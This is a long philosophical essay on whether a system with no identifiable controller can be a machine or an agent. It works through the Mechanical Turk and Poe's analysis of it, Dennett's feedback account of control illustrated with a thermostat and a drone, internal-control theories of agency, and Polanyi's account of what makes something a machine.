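# Whether a system that nobody controls can be an agent: machines, agents and persons

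## The claim that what nobody controls is neither machine nor agent

Philosophers of action study agents, or things that act, and try to say how they differ from things that only move when pushed. Most of their answers involve control. Control also matters in everyday reasoning. When no one can say who controls a system, such as a market, a termite colony or a program whose owner has vanished, people sometimes conclude that the system is not a machine, or that it is not an agent. That may be true of some systems, but whether it follows from the lack of a known controller depends on what "machine" and "agent" mean and on which kind of controller is missing.

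An early public quarrel of this kind was about a wooden chess player. Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian nobleman, built it in 1769 and showed it at the Viennese court the next year. A figure in Ottoman dress, soon known as the Turk, sat behind a cabinet three and a half feet long and moved the pieces with its left hand. It beat most of its opponents. Johann Maelzel, a Bavarian musician and showman, bought it after Kempelen's death and took it to the United States in the 1820s. A strong human player sat inside the cabinet on a sliding seat. Magnets in the chessmen pulled on small magnets under the board, which let him follow the game, and he worked the Turk's arm through a linkage. Before a game, Maelzel opened the cabinet's doors and held a candle behind the gears. The hidden player shifted out of the way of each door in turn, so the audience believed it had seen the whole interior at once.

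The audience did not know this and disagreed about how the Turk worked. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, printed in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836, Poe reported that able people everywhere took it for a "pure machine", meaning a device with no human agency in its movements. Others thought that Maelzel worked it through the feet of the box, or that a magnet did. A Paris pamphlet of 1785 proposed that a dwarf was inside, and a Dresden book of 1789 proposed a thin boy in the drawer. In an account from the 1780s, one old lady hid in a window seat because she believed an evil spirit had possessed it. Poe calls the pure-machine theory the general opinion, but according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path*, most people took the Turk for a fake and wondered only how it worked. Poe was writing to correct an error, so he had some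 reason to make it look common. On either account, people who could not name a controller reached opposite views of what the Turk was.

### What Poe got right and wrong

Poe correctly concluded that there was a man in the box. He relied on a long list of observations and two general arguments about machines, but both arguments are bad.

Poe compares the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In a calculation, he says, the data fix the second step, the second step fixes the third, and so on, so it is easy to imagine gears that run through the steps. In chess, no move necessarily follows from the one before. Even if the Turk's movements were determinate, its opponent's free choices would keep interrupting them. Poe concluded that a mind must regulate the Turk, and thought he could prove this a priori, without looking at the device.

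Poe assumes that a machine gets all its data at the start and then runs undisturbed to the end. But a machine can take each of the opponent's moves as a new datum and apply a fixed rule to the new position. That rule can determine the machine's next move even though the rules of chess leave it open. In *Mechanical Turk (example)*, a 2016 wiki entry, Yudkowsky notes both that Poe was right that the Turk had a hidden operator and that he argued carefully that no arrangement of wheels and gears could ever play chess.

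Poe's other general argument starts from the fact that the Turk sometimes lost. A pure machine, he wrote, "would always win". He reasoned that once an inventor had found the principle by which a machine could play a game, extending it would let the machine win a game, and extending it further would let it win all games. Since no inventor would leave such a device unfinished, he concluded that a Turk that lost was not a machine. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called this argument "a clear 'non sequitur'", because Poe assumes that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally. The Library of America (2018) reads the same lines as overconfidence in the invincibility of logic-based technology. The claim also contradicts itself, because two of Poe's pure machines playing each other could not both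 win. IBM's Deep Blue lost a game in the 1997 match in which it beat the world champion, and nobody took that loss as evidence of a hidden human player.

Poe's observations are much better. The full text, on Project Gutenberg, lists seventeen, and one amounts to an experiment. About two seconds before the Turk's arm moved, the drapery over its left shoulder stirred. Poe advises the opponent to make a move, let Maelzel copy it on the Turk's board, wait for the stir, and then take the move back. The arm stays still, although Maelzel has his back turned and has not yet undone the move on the Turk's board. This is a sound way to exclude Maelzel as the controller, since something in the apparatus must be responding to the opponent's board. Poe goes further and says that it must be a mind, but the test does not show this, because a sensing device might respond too.

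Poe also observed that a man named Schlumberger travelled with Maelzel and had no visible job beyond packing and unpacking. Nobody ever saw him during a game, and when he fell ill in Richmond the exhibitions stopped. A newspaper summary of June 1836, the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*, repeats this as a "corroborating circumstance". It is probably the strongest evidence in Poe's essay. Schlumberger was indeed the Turk's main operator in America, though Poe wrongly had him sit up inside the figure and watch the board through gauze in its chest.

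Poe himself trusted his a priori proof more than his observations. In a footnote to the observations, he says further argument is almost superfluous because he has already settled the matter, and he offers the list for friends who are more easily persuaded by suggestive reasoning than by a priori proof. But the proof was worthless, because what a machine could do in principle was no evidence of who was in the box. Poe identified the controller from the observations.

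### Machine, agent, person

Poe uses "pure machine" in a special sense, in which a thing is a machine because nobody controls it. This makes his usage awkward for the inference at issue here. In the ordinary sense, a machine is a mechanism that somebody made for a use, and the Turk was a machine with a man in it, as a crane is a machine with a driver in it. "Mechanism" is a broader term for parts whose organised activity produces some behaviour, whether or not anyone built them, so a heart is a mechanism. Philosophers dispute what counts as a machine, and some decide by asking whether the causes of a thing's motion lie outside it.

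According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. In the loosest sense of "act", in which acids act on metals, everything is an agent. Most philosophers use the word more narrowly, for beings that perform intentional actions, which are things done on purpose and usually for a reason. In the entry's example, a person turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. She did not mean to alert him, but doing so is still her action because it resulted from something she meant to do. An intention is the state of mind behind an intentional action. On an older view, it is just a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Many philosophers now treat it as a distinct state that guides planning and carries the action through.

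In philosophy, "intentionality" usually means the property of being about something, not the property of being done on purpose. A belief that the bridge is shut is about the bridge, and a fear of spiders is about spiders, even though people don't have that fear on purpose. The two ideas are connected in the standard theory of action, on which beliefs, desires and intentions, which are all about something, cause what an agent does.

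It is an open question how much of this an agent needs. The Stanford entry allows that there may be simpler agents with no such states, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of more elementary kinds. The question matters here because someone who reserves "agent" for beings with beliefs and plans can deny that a termite colony is one without mentioning who controls it.

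A person is an agent with further capacities that make it answerable for what it does. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives, so that a person can want not to be moved by a desire she has. Some agents, then, may not be persons. The definitions leave open whether a machine can be an agent, so proving that something is a machine would not prove that it isn't an agent.

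Lawyers use "agent" in an almost opposite sense, which requires an outside controller. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the standard American definition, from the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under that definition, one person, the principal, agrees to have another, the agent, act for her and under her control, and the agent accepts the role. An estate agent is an everyday example. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty.

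In philosophy, an agent is the source of its own actions, and heavy outside control counts against its being one, as with a puppet. This is compatible with the legal sense of "agent", because the law requires less control than it seems to. In an overview of the doctrine, the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) describes the condition as a *right* of control, which a principal can hold without using it at every step. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier. The agent chooses one, and the law treats a reasonable choice as authorised. They also stress that the agent agrees to the arrangement, which software does not. A being that can consent, use discretion and be disloyal is already an agent in the philosophical sense. The legal term names a role that such a being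 takes on, as "tenant" does. When a client dismisses his broker, she stops being his agent but keeps her ability to act.

### The inference, step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning from "nobody can say who controls it" runs like this:

1. Every machine has a controller. (For the other conclusion: every agent has a controller.)
2. Nobody can say who or what controls this system.
3. If nobody can say who or what controls a system, nothing controls it.
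4. So this system is not a machine. (Or: so it is not an agent.)

People who argue this way tend not to state line 3. With that line included, anyone who accepts the first three lines must accept the fourth, provided that "controller" means the same thing throughout. Often it does not. For example, when a program still runs on a network after its author has died, "Nobody controls it" means that no owner or operator steers it from outside, while "Every agent controls what it does" means that agents direct their own actions. Both sentences may be true, but it doesn't follow that the program is not an agent.

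So it matters which of three things someone means by saying that a system has no identifiable controller. There may be a controller whom nobody can name, as with the Turk. There may be no outside controller, meaning nothing beyond the system's boundary steers it. Or there may be no inner controller, meaning no part inside gathers the system's information and directs the rest. Each meaning can be paired with either conclusion, that the system is not a machine or that it is not an agent, which makes six claims.

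| What "no identifiable controller" means | "So it is not a machine" | "So it is not an agent" |
|---|---|---|
| It has a controller, but nobody can name it | A thing whose controller nobody can name is not a machine | A thing whose controller nobody can name is not an agent |
| It has no outside controller | A thing that nothing outside steers is not a machine | A thing that nothing outside steers is not an agent |
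| It has no inner controller | A thing with no directing part is not a machine | A thing with no directing part is not an agent |

The claim can be read in several ways, some more plausible than others. The idea that a machine needs an outside controller sounds right for a crane but odd for a clock, which runs all night while its owner sleeps. A defender can reply that whoever wound the clock controls it. Whether this reply works depends on whether starting something is enough to control it, or whether control also requires adjusting it in response to what happens. In law, an agent has an outside controller by definition, but if philosophers required the same of agents, a hermit could not act. Hardly anyone would say that a machine needs a part that directs the rest, since a mousetrap has no such part.

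The serious claim is that an agent needs an inner controller. If an agent directs itself, it is natural to suppose that some part of it does the directing. Whether this is true matters for every system with no one in charge, including the market, which some would call an agent and others only a crowd of agents.

### What follows from not knowing the controller

The two claims about a controller whom nobody can name fail because they are arguments from ignorance. We can't infer what a system is from the fact that nobody knows who controls it. In 1857 Silas Mitchell, whose father had been the Turk's last private owner, published the first full account of how it worked. If being a machine depended on people's ability to name the controller, the Turk would have become a machine that year, three years after a fire had destroyed it. During a game, the same box would even have been a machine for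 Maelzel, who knew who was in the cabinet, and something else for the front row, who did not.

Whether people can say who controls a machine can also change back and forth while the machine stays the same. On a hot day in Baltimore in 1827, Schlumberger grew faint and climbed out of the cabinet of Maelzel's chess automaton. Two boys on a roof saw him, and the *Baltimore Gazette* printed the story on its front page. Few people believed it. The *National Intelligencer* in Washington took the report for one of Maelzel's publicity tricks, and nine years later Poe was still treating the secret as unsolved, although the report of the hidden controller had been in print all that time.

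Failed searches can still be evidence. If people look for a controller in a way that would probably find one, and find none, then probably there is none. How far the failure should move anyone depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone gives a hidden controller a probability *p* before the search, and that the search would find an existing controller with probability *d* and never reports one that is not there. After a failed search the probability of a hidden controller is

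*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If the odds start even, a failed search that would have succeeded nine times in ten lowers the probability to about 9 per cent, while one that would have succeeded one time in twenty lowers it only to about 49 per cent.

Maelzel designed his opening of the doors to be a weak search. Poe noticed that the order of the doors sometimes varied, but never in a way that would have exposed a man inside. Maelzel never opened the main compartment without first shutting the back door of the cupboard beside it. The spectators learned almost nothing, though they felt they had inspected everything. The test with a magnet was also weaker than it looked. Maelzel let people leave a powerful lodestone on the box throughout the show, and Poe reasoned that it would have upset any magnetic works within. The Turk did have magnets inside, placed so that an outside one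 would not disturb them. Rolling the cabinet about the room was a better test. It would have broken any linkage through the floor, so the audience could rightly conclude that there was none.

Even a perfect search, though, establishes line 3's "nothing controls it" only for the kind of controller the searchers were looking for. If Maelzel had let a spectator take the cabinet apart between moves, and it had held only gears, the audience would have known that no person was playing. The cabinet would have been a pure machine in Poe's usage, and in ordinary usage a machine that needed no operator. The audience still would not have known whether some part of the gearing directed the rest, or whether anything in the box was acting.

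## What it is to control something

Everything that happens to a system has causes, but most of those causes do not control it. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who returned to this point for decades, contrasted a fired bullet with a guided missile. A gunman sets the bullet's course but cannot correct it after firing, so if a gust pushes the bullet to the left, it misses. When a guided missile drifts left, its guidance system detects the drift and moves the fins to bring it back. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) also uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to distinguish control from causation.

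In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. The definition is limited to normal states because no controller can do everything. A driver in full control of a car still can't make it go sideways. The word "can" is harder to interpret if determinism is true and the past and the laws of nature leave only one future open. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained in his draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988) that Dennett was never concrete enough about this. He offered a definition he had worked out with Patrick Hayes in 1969. Suppose several simple machines are wired together and send each other signals. Machine 1 can put machine 3 into state 7 by time 10 if some sequence of signals from machine 1 would do it, even if the signals it will actually send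 won't. "Can" then describes what would follow from different signals, so it makes sense even in a deterministic system.

Dennett's definition implies that the past and the laws of nature cause us to act as we do but don't control us. The past has no desires, and it gets no information about how we are doing. *Elbow Room* compares the past to NASA staff whose spacecraft have gone out of reach. Sunlight reflected from the Earth still arrives at the craft, so there is a causal link, but no one can use it to steer them.

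This result depends on the definition of control. Under a looser definition, which Dennett attributes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. In that sense the sun controls the shadow on a sundial, and the past may well control us. The blog post *Moral Responsibility* (2022) quotes Dennett's remark that a roughly normal past contains "the causal chains that turned you into an autonomous, self-controlling agent", and objects that nobody is the cause of himself. That is true, but it bears more on whether people deserve blame than on whether the past controls them. A parent who teaches a child to ride a bicycle, for example, helps cause every later ride without steering any of them.

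*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) ties control to mental states instead of feedback. On its account, a person controls whether she raises her arm if her intention makes the difference, meaning that she wouldn't raise it without the intention and would still raise it with the intention in similar circumstances. The exact state of her neurons is too specific to make the difference, since she would also have raised her arm if slightly different neurons had fired. A good marksman therefore controls where his bullet lands, because he would have hit the other post if he had meant to. On the feedback account, he controls the rifle until he fires, but not the bullet. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the feedback account distinguishes the bullet from the missile.

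### A feedback loop in numbers

A thermostat is the standard example of feedback. Take a room on a day when it is 5°C outside. Each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature and the temperature outside. The heater, when it is on, adds 3 degrees an hour. The loop runs like this:

1. The householder turns the dial to 20°C. This is the set point.
2. A sensor reads the temperature of the room, say 19.5°C. This is the measurement.
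3. The device compares the two. The room is half a degree too cold, and that difference is the error.
4. The device switches the heater on and leaves it on until the sensor reads 20.5°C. This is the correction.
5. Meanwhile the weather turns, or someone opens a window. These are disturbances. The device doesn't need to identify them, because they change the room's temperature and the sensor picks up the change.

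When it is 5°C outside, the heater runs for about 40 minutes and then stays off for about 40. At −5°C, it runs for two hours at a time and stays off for 24 minutes, and the room stays between 19.5 and 20.5°C. If a timer that runs the heater for 40 minutes in every 80 replaces the thermostat, the room still stays at about 20°C on the milder day, but it sinks to about 10°C on the colder one. The timer affects the room's temperature as much as the thermostat did, but it gets no information about that temperature, so it is in the same position as the gunman.

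The thermostat has limits too. Its heater can keep the room at most 30 degrees warmer than the air outside, so when it is −15°C outside, the room gets no warmer than 15°C, whatever the dial is set to.

Engineers write all this more generally. In the notation of Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, *x* is the state of the thing under control, *u* the controller's output, *w* the disturbance and *y* the measurement. The rate of change of *x* depends on *x*, *u* and *w*, and the measurement *y* depends on *x* and *w*. For the room, with *T* for its temperature, *E* for the temperature outside and *u* equal to 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, the first equation is

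d*T*/d*t* = 3*u* − 0.1(*T* − *E*).

The disturbance also appears in the measurement because it can corrupt the reading. For example, a draught on the sensor will make the thermostat overheat a room that was already warm enough.

Something can return to a steady state without being controlled. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, but it would be odd to say that the bowl controls it. The philosopher Jason Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, borrows a test from Donald MacKay. In a control system, the input determines the form of the output without supplying all of its energy. A tiny current in a thermostat, for example, switches on a heater that draws thousands of times as much power. The marble fails this test because the push that moves it up the side also supplies the energy that brings it back. Winning adds that the condition detected must be systematically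 related to the effect produced, as a cold room is to a running heater.

### Who controls the room

It is harder to say who or what controls the temperature than to say what each part of the loop does. The householder is a good candidate. She wants 20°C and could have had 18 or 22, so she meets Dennett's definition. She also meets the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), on which an entity is in control if it can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The device does not meet this second definition, because it can't set its own goal. The householder can be in control even while she is asleep and the heater switches on and off. In the paper's example, a delivery company lets the driver decide how to drive the truck, and a shepherd can control a herd through a dog without controlling each sheep at every moment. The paper also allows the controller to be a fuzzy collective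 whose goals observers merely attribute to it, so a system can have a controller that is hard to name.

But the thermostat could also be what controls the room, because it takes the measurements and makes the corrections. The two answers are compatible if X can control Z by controlling how Y controls Z, which tsvibt (2022) calls transmission. Here, the householder controls the room by controlling how the thermostat controls it.

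The designer has a weaker claim. He chose the half-degree margin and the numbers on the dial, which affect every room where one of his thermostats hangs. But he gets no information from those rooms, so once a thermostat has left the factory, he has about as much control over it as the gunman has over the bullet after firing. The householder can end up in the same position. If she sets the dial, moves out and never comes back, she has caused the room to be at 20°C tonight, but she no longer controls it. The loop still corrects for the weather as well as it did before, so there can still be control within a system after it has lost its last outside controller.

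Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, would reject that description of at least some thermostats. He reserves "controller" for a system that sorts its inputs into categories of its own and matches them to categories of output. A simple analogue thermostat may not do this, so he calls it a "regulator" and says that the person who designed, built or installed it is the one in control. Awkwardly, this seems to mean that replacing the analogue parts with a digital circuit that sorts readings into "too cold" and "warm enough" would transfer control from a person to the thermostat, even if the room stayed at the same temperature. It is also hard to see how someone who left years ago is controlling the room's temperature tonight. Winning's later paper on closed-ended control drops this condition and counts negative feedback, in which the correction opposes the error,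 as control.

### Whether every controller is an agent

Dennett later claimed that control requires a controller, "an agent of sorts". This is a problem for the many people who want to explain agency by control, such as Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1970 that control distinguishes action from mere behaviour. If an agent is a thing that controls what it does, and only agents can control things, then we can't find out whether something is an agent without already knowing whether it, or some part of it, is one. A definition in a poster by Kearns has the same problem. It holds that an agent controls a state of affairs to the degree that her "pro-attitudes", such as wanting or intending it, cause it in the right way and make it probable. This works well for a tightrope walker, but it can't explain what an agent is because it already assumes that there is one.

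The circle disappears if a component can do the controlling, but then control can exist with no one in charge. Winning gives a good reason to accept this. Biologists explain much of what happens in a cell by control operations, and a set point in such an explanation is only the system's causal disposition to move toward one value. The explanation doesn't require a molecule to know what would be good for the cell. Winning imagines a bad explanation of respiration on which the enzyme fumarase "does whatever is best" to help it along. That would credit a molecule with something close to practical wisdom and leave the wisdom unexplained. Winning calls the kind of control in this imagined explanation open-ended. In closed-ended control, the same input always produces the same output, and a component can do this without being an agent.

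One reply open to Dennett is to stress the words "of sorts". In a lecture abstract in *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett (2018) calls autonomy self-control and finds simple forms of it in bacteria, oak trees and ants. These organisms need to be sensitive to what matters to them, but not conscious. If agency comes in degrees, a full agent can contain controllers that are agents to a smaller degree, and the explanation makes progress at each step.

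Dennett denied that the brain has any central controller, as Ismael discusses. He broke the homunculus, an imaginary little man in the head, into a team of stupider ones, each made of stupider ones still. According to *multiple drafts*, a page on the website Conscious Entities, he expected this hierarchy to end in neurons that worked as simple switches. The page's mild objection is that the small parts should be called black boxes, because a homunculus by definition has the full set of human abilities. Dennett later decided that he had underestimated neurons, and that they are themselves agents that compete for control and resources. The AI & Humanity Lab's *Desire homuncularism* builds on this later view and proposes that complex desires must consist of simpler desires.

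The earlier version answers the circularity charge better. If the hierarchy ends in switches, the lowest-level controllers are not agents in any interesting sense, and agency consists of enough such control in the right arrangement. If it ends in neurons that already want things, someone still has to explain how neurons can have wants when the molecules they are made of do not. Dennett could still call a switch "an agent of sorts", but the phrase would then mean no more than "a controller" and would also apply to a thermostat in an empty house.

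He doesn't need the stronger claim that controllers have to be agents. The past gets no feedback and can't correct anything, which is enough to show that it doesn't control us.

### The drone

Dennett's main illustration in his last years was a military drone. At first a human pilot flies it from the ground. Dennett's Amherst lecture describes the remote control panel as a control centre moved outside the machine, with the screens and buttons that people wrongly imagine inside their own heads. The pilot depends on signals travelling both to and from the drone. If the camera picture stops arriving, her commands still move the drone, but she can no longer steer it anywhere in particular.

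In a thought experiment in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience*, Dennett asks what one would have to put on board a remotely piloted drone, and in what order, for it to be autonomous when someone cut its "puppet strings". Suppose the first device put on board holds the altitude, the second avoids obstacles, and the third picks the route. With each addition, the pilot has less to do and a break in the radio link does less harm. The drone starts with only an outside controller and ends with none, but there need not be a single step that turns it from a puppet into something that controls itself.

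In *growing autonomy 2*, Bortolotti (2019) reports a talk in which Dennett and Keith Frankish went through the stages in more detail. They begin with a Recogniser, which has sensors, layers of detectors for particular features, and a set of controllers whose outputs compete to move the drone. Engineers send it out, review its performance and tune it. In their view, it has reasons for what it does, but its architecture is fixed, so it can't learn to recognise anything new. A Regulator can, because it generates new detectors and controllers and monitors how its responses turn out. The next stages are a Reporter and then a Ruminator, which interprets signals it has produced itself. They suggest that the Ruminator becomes conscious of the world as the world appears to it.

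Eslami and Yu place agency at a different stage. They call a system autonomous if it produces its own control signals without outside help, and an agent only if it can also change how it produces them. Their scale runs from following a fixed rule, through adjusting the rule's parameters, switching between strategies and rearranging the parts, to revising the goal. The thermostat, at the bottom, is fully autonomous but by their definition not an agent, and the Recogniser ranks hardly any higher. The definition is made for engineers, who need to know which systems can become unstable, and it would exclude an animal that never learns. Still, it shows that "nothing outside steers it" is a much weaker claim than "it is an agent". *Free Will*, a chapter from Open Book Publishers, makes a similar point with a light bulb, which works by itself as long as it has power but can't adjust to anything.

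### Agency as internal control

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, develop a general theory from the drone's progress. They hold that a thing is an agent to the extent that the structures that direct it are inside it. They distinguish agency from goal-directedness. A thing is goal-directed, in their sense, if it tends to return to its course after being disturbed and to find that course from different starting points. It gets its direction from a "field", a larger structure that surrounds it. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from the pile takes its direction from polarised light in the sky, and when experimenters fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could not get away from the pile. Even a stone falling down a well is slightly goal-directed on this theory, but it isn't an agent to any noticeable degree because it directs no part of itself.

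In their clearest pair of cases, two swimmers move away from the shore. A rip current carries the first one out, however hard he swims against it. The second swims out on purpose to get away from some noisy children. The first swimmer is still an agent in his struggles, but his movement away from the shore is not his doing. An outside influence, the noise, affects the second swimmer too, but her desire for peace and quiet, which is a state of her own brain, directs her muscles, so swimming out is her own act.

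In a food gradient, the bacterium *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling at random. It swims straight for longer where there is more food, so on average it moves toward the food. Without a gradient, it swims and tumbles in the same way but moves in no particular direction overall. Babcock and McShea say that the aimless bacterium has *more* agency, because nothing outside it now directs it. For the same reason, they say, the beetle with its eyes covered has more agency than the one that can see the sky. They know that many readers will think this goes too far, and they reply that the most agency is not the best amount, since the aimless bacterium starves.

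The readers have a point. Blindfolding a driver removes an outside influence on where the car goes, but nobody thinks it gives the driver more control. Babcock and McShea reach their result because they use "control" in the loose sense that Dennett attributes to Skinner, in which one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up in the second. The bacterium's insides do control its tail in that sense, with or without food. On the feedback account, the bacterium in the gradient controls more, since it can steer toward something and register whether it is getting closer. Babcock and McShea also borrow Dennett's argument that determinism is no threat to agency, with the example of a person who determines how dice land without controlling them. That argument works for dice because the link between the person and the result is unreliable. It doesn't show that the past lacks control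 over us, because only a feedback requirement would rule the past out, and the loose sense doesn't have one.

There is also a puzzle about the phrase "control of the self by the self", which is how they sum up agency. David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) defines control mathematically and derives the result that no device can control itself. In his definition, a device has a setting *X* and a yes-or-no conclusion *Y*. It controls some quantity Γ if, for every yes-or-no question *f* about Γ and each answer *b*, there is a setting *x* such that

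*X* = *x* implies *Y* = *f*(Γ) = *b*.

The setting must force the answer, and the device must also conclude correctly what the answer is. Suppose Γ is the device's own conclusion, and the question is "Is your conclusion 'no'?" The device is wrong whether it concludes "yes" or "no", so no setting meets both conditions. Few people who talk about self-control have such a demanding definition in mind, but this result is a good reason to read "self-control" as control of one part by another. Babcock and McShea can accept that reading, since on their theory larger structures in an organism direct smaller ones.

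Winning thinks an account like theirs leaves something out. For him, controlling a thing means influencing the *right* aspects of it, in the right ways and at the right times. He starts from Rescher's distinction between control and influence. Vitamin pills may make a cold less likely, but they don't give anyone control over catching one. A casino that can only shift the odds on its roulette wheel influences the wheel but doesn't control it, as it would if it could choose the number. Even when no person is there to judge which influence is right, Winning says, a system can have a standard of its own if it sorts conditions into kinds and has a fixed response for each. In effect, the system treats that response as the appropriate one, but it need not have any view on whether it is doing well. According to Winning, a drunk driver has the same control over the car as when sober but exercises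 it less effectively.

Winning argues that without some standard, almost anything would count as a controller, and we might have to say that the sun controls the planets. But requiring feedback already excludes the sun. If a passing star nudged a planet, the planet would settle into a new orbit, and nothing would bring it back to the old one. Winning's account does better with broken controllers. A thermostat wired backwards heats a hot room, and we want to say that it is controlling badly. A purely causal description covers only what the device does, so we need a standard to call that a mistake. For a thermostat, the standard probably comes from the people who use it.

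### Where the inside ends

A theory of agency as internal control needs an account of what counts as internal. Babcock and McShea write that "everything changes" at the boundary of the individual, but admit that the boundary can be hard to find. If an insect colony is to some degree an organism, then for many purposes a single ant is only a part of it. They reply that agency comes in degrees, so it can be vague where individuals are vague. This reply deals with blurred boundaries, but it helps less when there are two sharp ones to choose from. The householder is an outside controller if the boundary is drawn around the thermostat and an inner one if it is drawn around the whole household, even though the wiring is the same in both cases.

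Whether the controller is inside or outside the skin doesn't settle whether a body is a puppet either. In Dennett's story *Where Am I?*, surgeons take out a man's brain, keep it alive in Houston, and connect it to his body by radio so that the body can go on a dangerous mission. It seems wrong to call the body a puppet, even with its controller so far away, because the brain that moves it is the man's own. Speaking to Shevlin in *Interview with Daniel Dennett*, Dennett brings up the opposite case from the film *Men in Black*, in which a human-looking body is a puppet worked by a little green man inside its head.

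The two cases differ in whose wants are in control. The man in the first story goes where he wants to go, by an unusual route. In the second, the wants belong to the little green man, who could climb out and still have them. A defender of internal control can therefore say that "inside" means part of the same agent, wherever that part is. But then we have to know which agent a part belongs to before we can tell whether the control is internal, and internal control was supposed to explain what makes something an agent. The Turk raises the same difficulty. Schlumberger sat inside the cabinet, but whether he was an internal or external controller depends on whether "the Turk" means the apparatus alone or the apparatus with a man in it.

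## What makes something a machine

Whatever "the Turk" refers to, the cabinet with its gears and linkage was a machine, and there are several possible reasons for calling it one. Kempelen made it to be used, and Schlumberger operated it. The push that moved its arm came from outside the apparatus, and its parts worked together to produce an effect. Usually all of these reasons apply at once, so nobody has to choose between them, but when a controller disappears, some can still apply while others no longer do.

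Any definition of "machine" has to deal with systems that run without anyone controlling them. A power loom driven by a mill's steam engine keeps weaving after its weaver dies, until the shuttle runs out of thread. A space probe whose receiver has failed can no longer take commands, but its computer still fires the thrusters to keep the antenna pointed at Earth. A heart beats although nobody built it or operates it, and each beat starts in a patch of cells in its own wall.

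### Something that somebody made for a use

*Life's Irreducible Structure* (Polanyi, 1968) starts from the Oxford Dictionary, which defines a machine as an apparatus that applies mechanical power through interrelated parts, each with a definite function. Polanyi adds that people make machines out of inanimate material, and that the parts should together serve "a possible human purpose". On this definition, the loom is a machine even when nobody is standing at it. The probe is also a machine, but the heart isn't. A machine needs a maker, but the maker doesn't have to remain in control of it. The engineers who designed the probe may all have died by now, and any still alive have no more control over it than a thermostat's designer has over the temperature of a householder's room.

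Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, used machines to argue that physics and chemistry can't explain life. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The laws of physics and chemistry hold in a working loom, and they hold just as well after someone has smashed it. So the laws alone don't determine that the matter forms a loom.
2. The loom's structure is what physicists call a boundary condition, a circumstance in which the laws operate but which they don't fix. When Galileo rolled balls down a slope, he chose the angle, and the laws of motion did not.
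3. People who build machines choose boundary conditions that harness the laws for a purpose. A machine is therefore under "dual control", by the laws that govern its matter and by the design that restricts what the matter can do.
4. Living things are under dual control too. An animal's organs harness physical and chemical processes, and its DNA guides their growth. Chemical forces don't fix the order of the bases in DNA, just as the chemistry of ink doesn't fix the order of letters on a page. If they did, the sequence could carry no information.
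5. So neither machines nor living things can be reduced to physics and chemistry.

Polanyi's argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Laws never predict anything on their own. An astronomer predicting an eclipse also needs to know where the Moon is, but that doesn't put eclipses beyond physics. Similarly, a physicist who knew both the laws and the loom's structure could predict every throw of the shuttle. Polanyi is right, though, that she might not realise the loom was for making cloth. At a 1967 symposium where Polanyi spoke, the philosopher Ernest Nagel made a related objection. He said that higher-level laws may contain terms that lower-level laws lack, but this doesn't prove that the lower-level laws can't explain them.

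Polanyi knew that rivers and planets have boundary conditions too. He compared these to a saucepan, which interests the cook only because it holds the soup, whereas in a machine the boundary itself interests us. But he also allowed that we can sometimes turn one kind of boundary into the other by shifting our attention. If so, the distinction depends partly on our interests and can't be a division in nature that separates machines and living things from everything else. "Control" also overstates what a design does, since the loom's design does nothing to correct the problem when damp swells the frame and the shuttle begins to stick.

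In a machine, somebody outside sets the boundary conditions. In *Downward Causation*, Juarrero argues that Polanyi wrongly extended this idea to living things. When someone heats a pan of water evenly from below, the water can form rolling six-sided cells, but the pan and the heat still come from outside. She contrasts this with the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, in which one product is needed for its own production. Past a threshold, the mixture starts to alternate between blue and red. Juarrero says the loop of reactions creates the boundary conditions for this pattern without any external agent. A chemist still has to mix the ingredients, so the example involves more outside help than she suggests, but the chemist doesn't impose the pattern. A structure such as a heart can therefore harness physical laws without having a designer.

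### Something that somebody operates

In *Agency in Machines, Biology, and Humans*, Wyard ranks things partly by how they relate to the people who use them. A pebble is inanimate matter, but it becomes a tool when someone uses it, because its effects then trace back to that person. A tool with jointed, moving parts, such as a loom, is a machine. Wyard ranks "autonomous machines", such as steam engines, and "intelligent machines", such as computers, above these.

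A machine remains a machine when nobody is using it, unlike a pebble, which stops being a tool soon after the person drops it. Nobody would say that the loom stopped being a machine when the weaver died and became one again when the foreman found a replacement, or that a new loom still in its crate is not yet a machine. If being a machine depended on having a user, Wyard's steam engines would also be hard to classify. Some writers even consider running unattended typical of machines. The Nature Institute's *Of Machines, Organisms, and Agency*, which opposes the machine view of life, describes a machine as something that "rolls along" from the arrangement its designers gave it, as long as nothing interferes. On that description, the loom is still a machine after the weaver's death, and perhaps a slightly better example of one.

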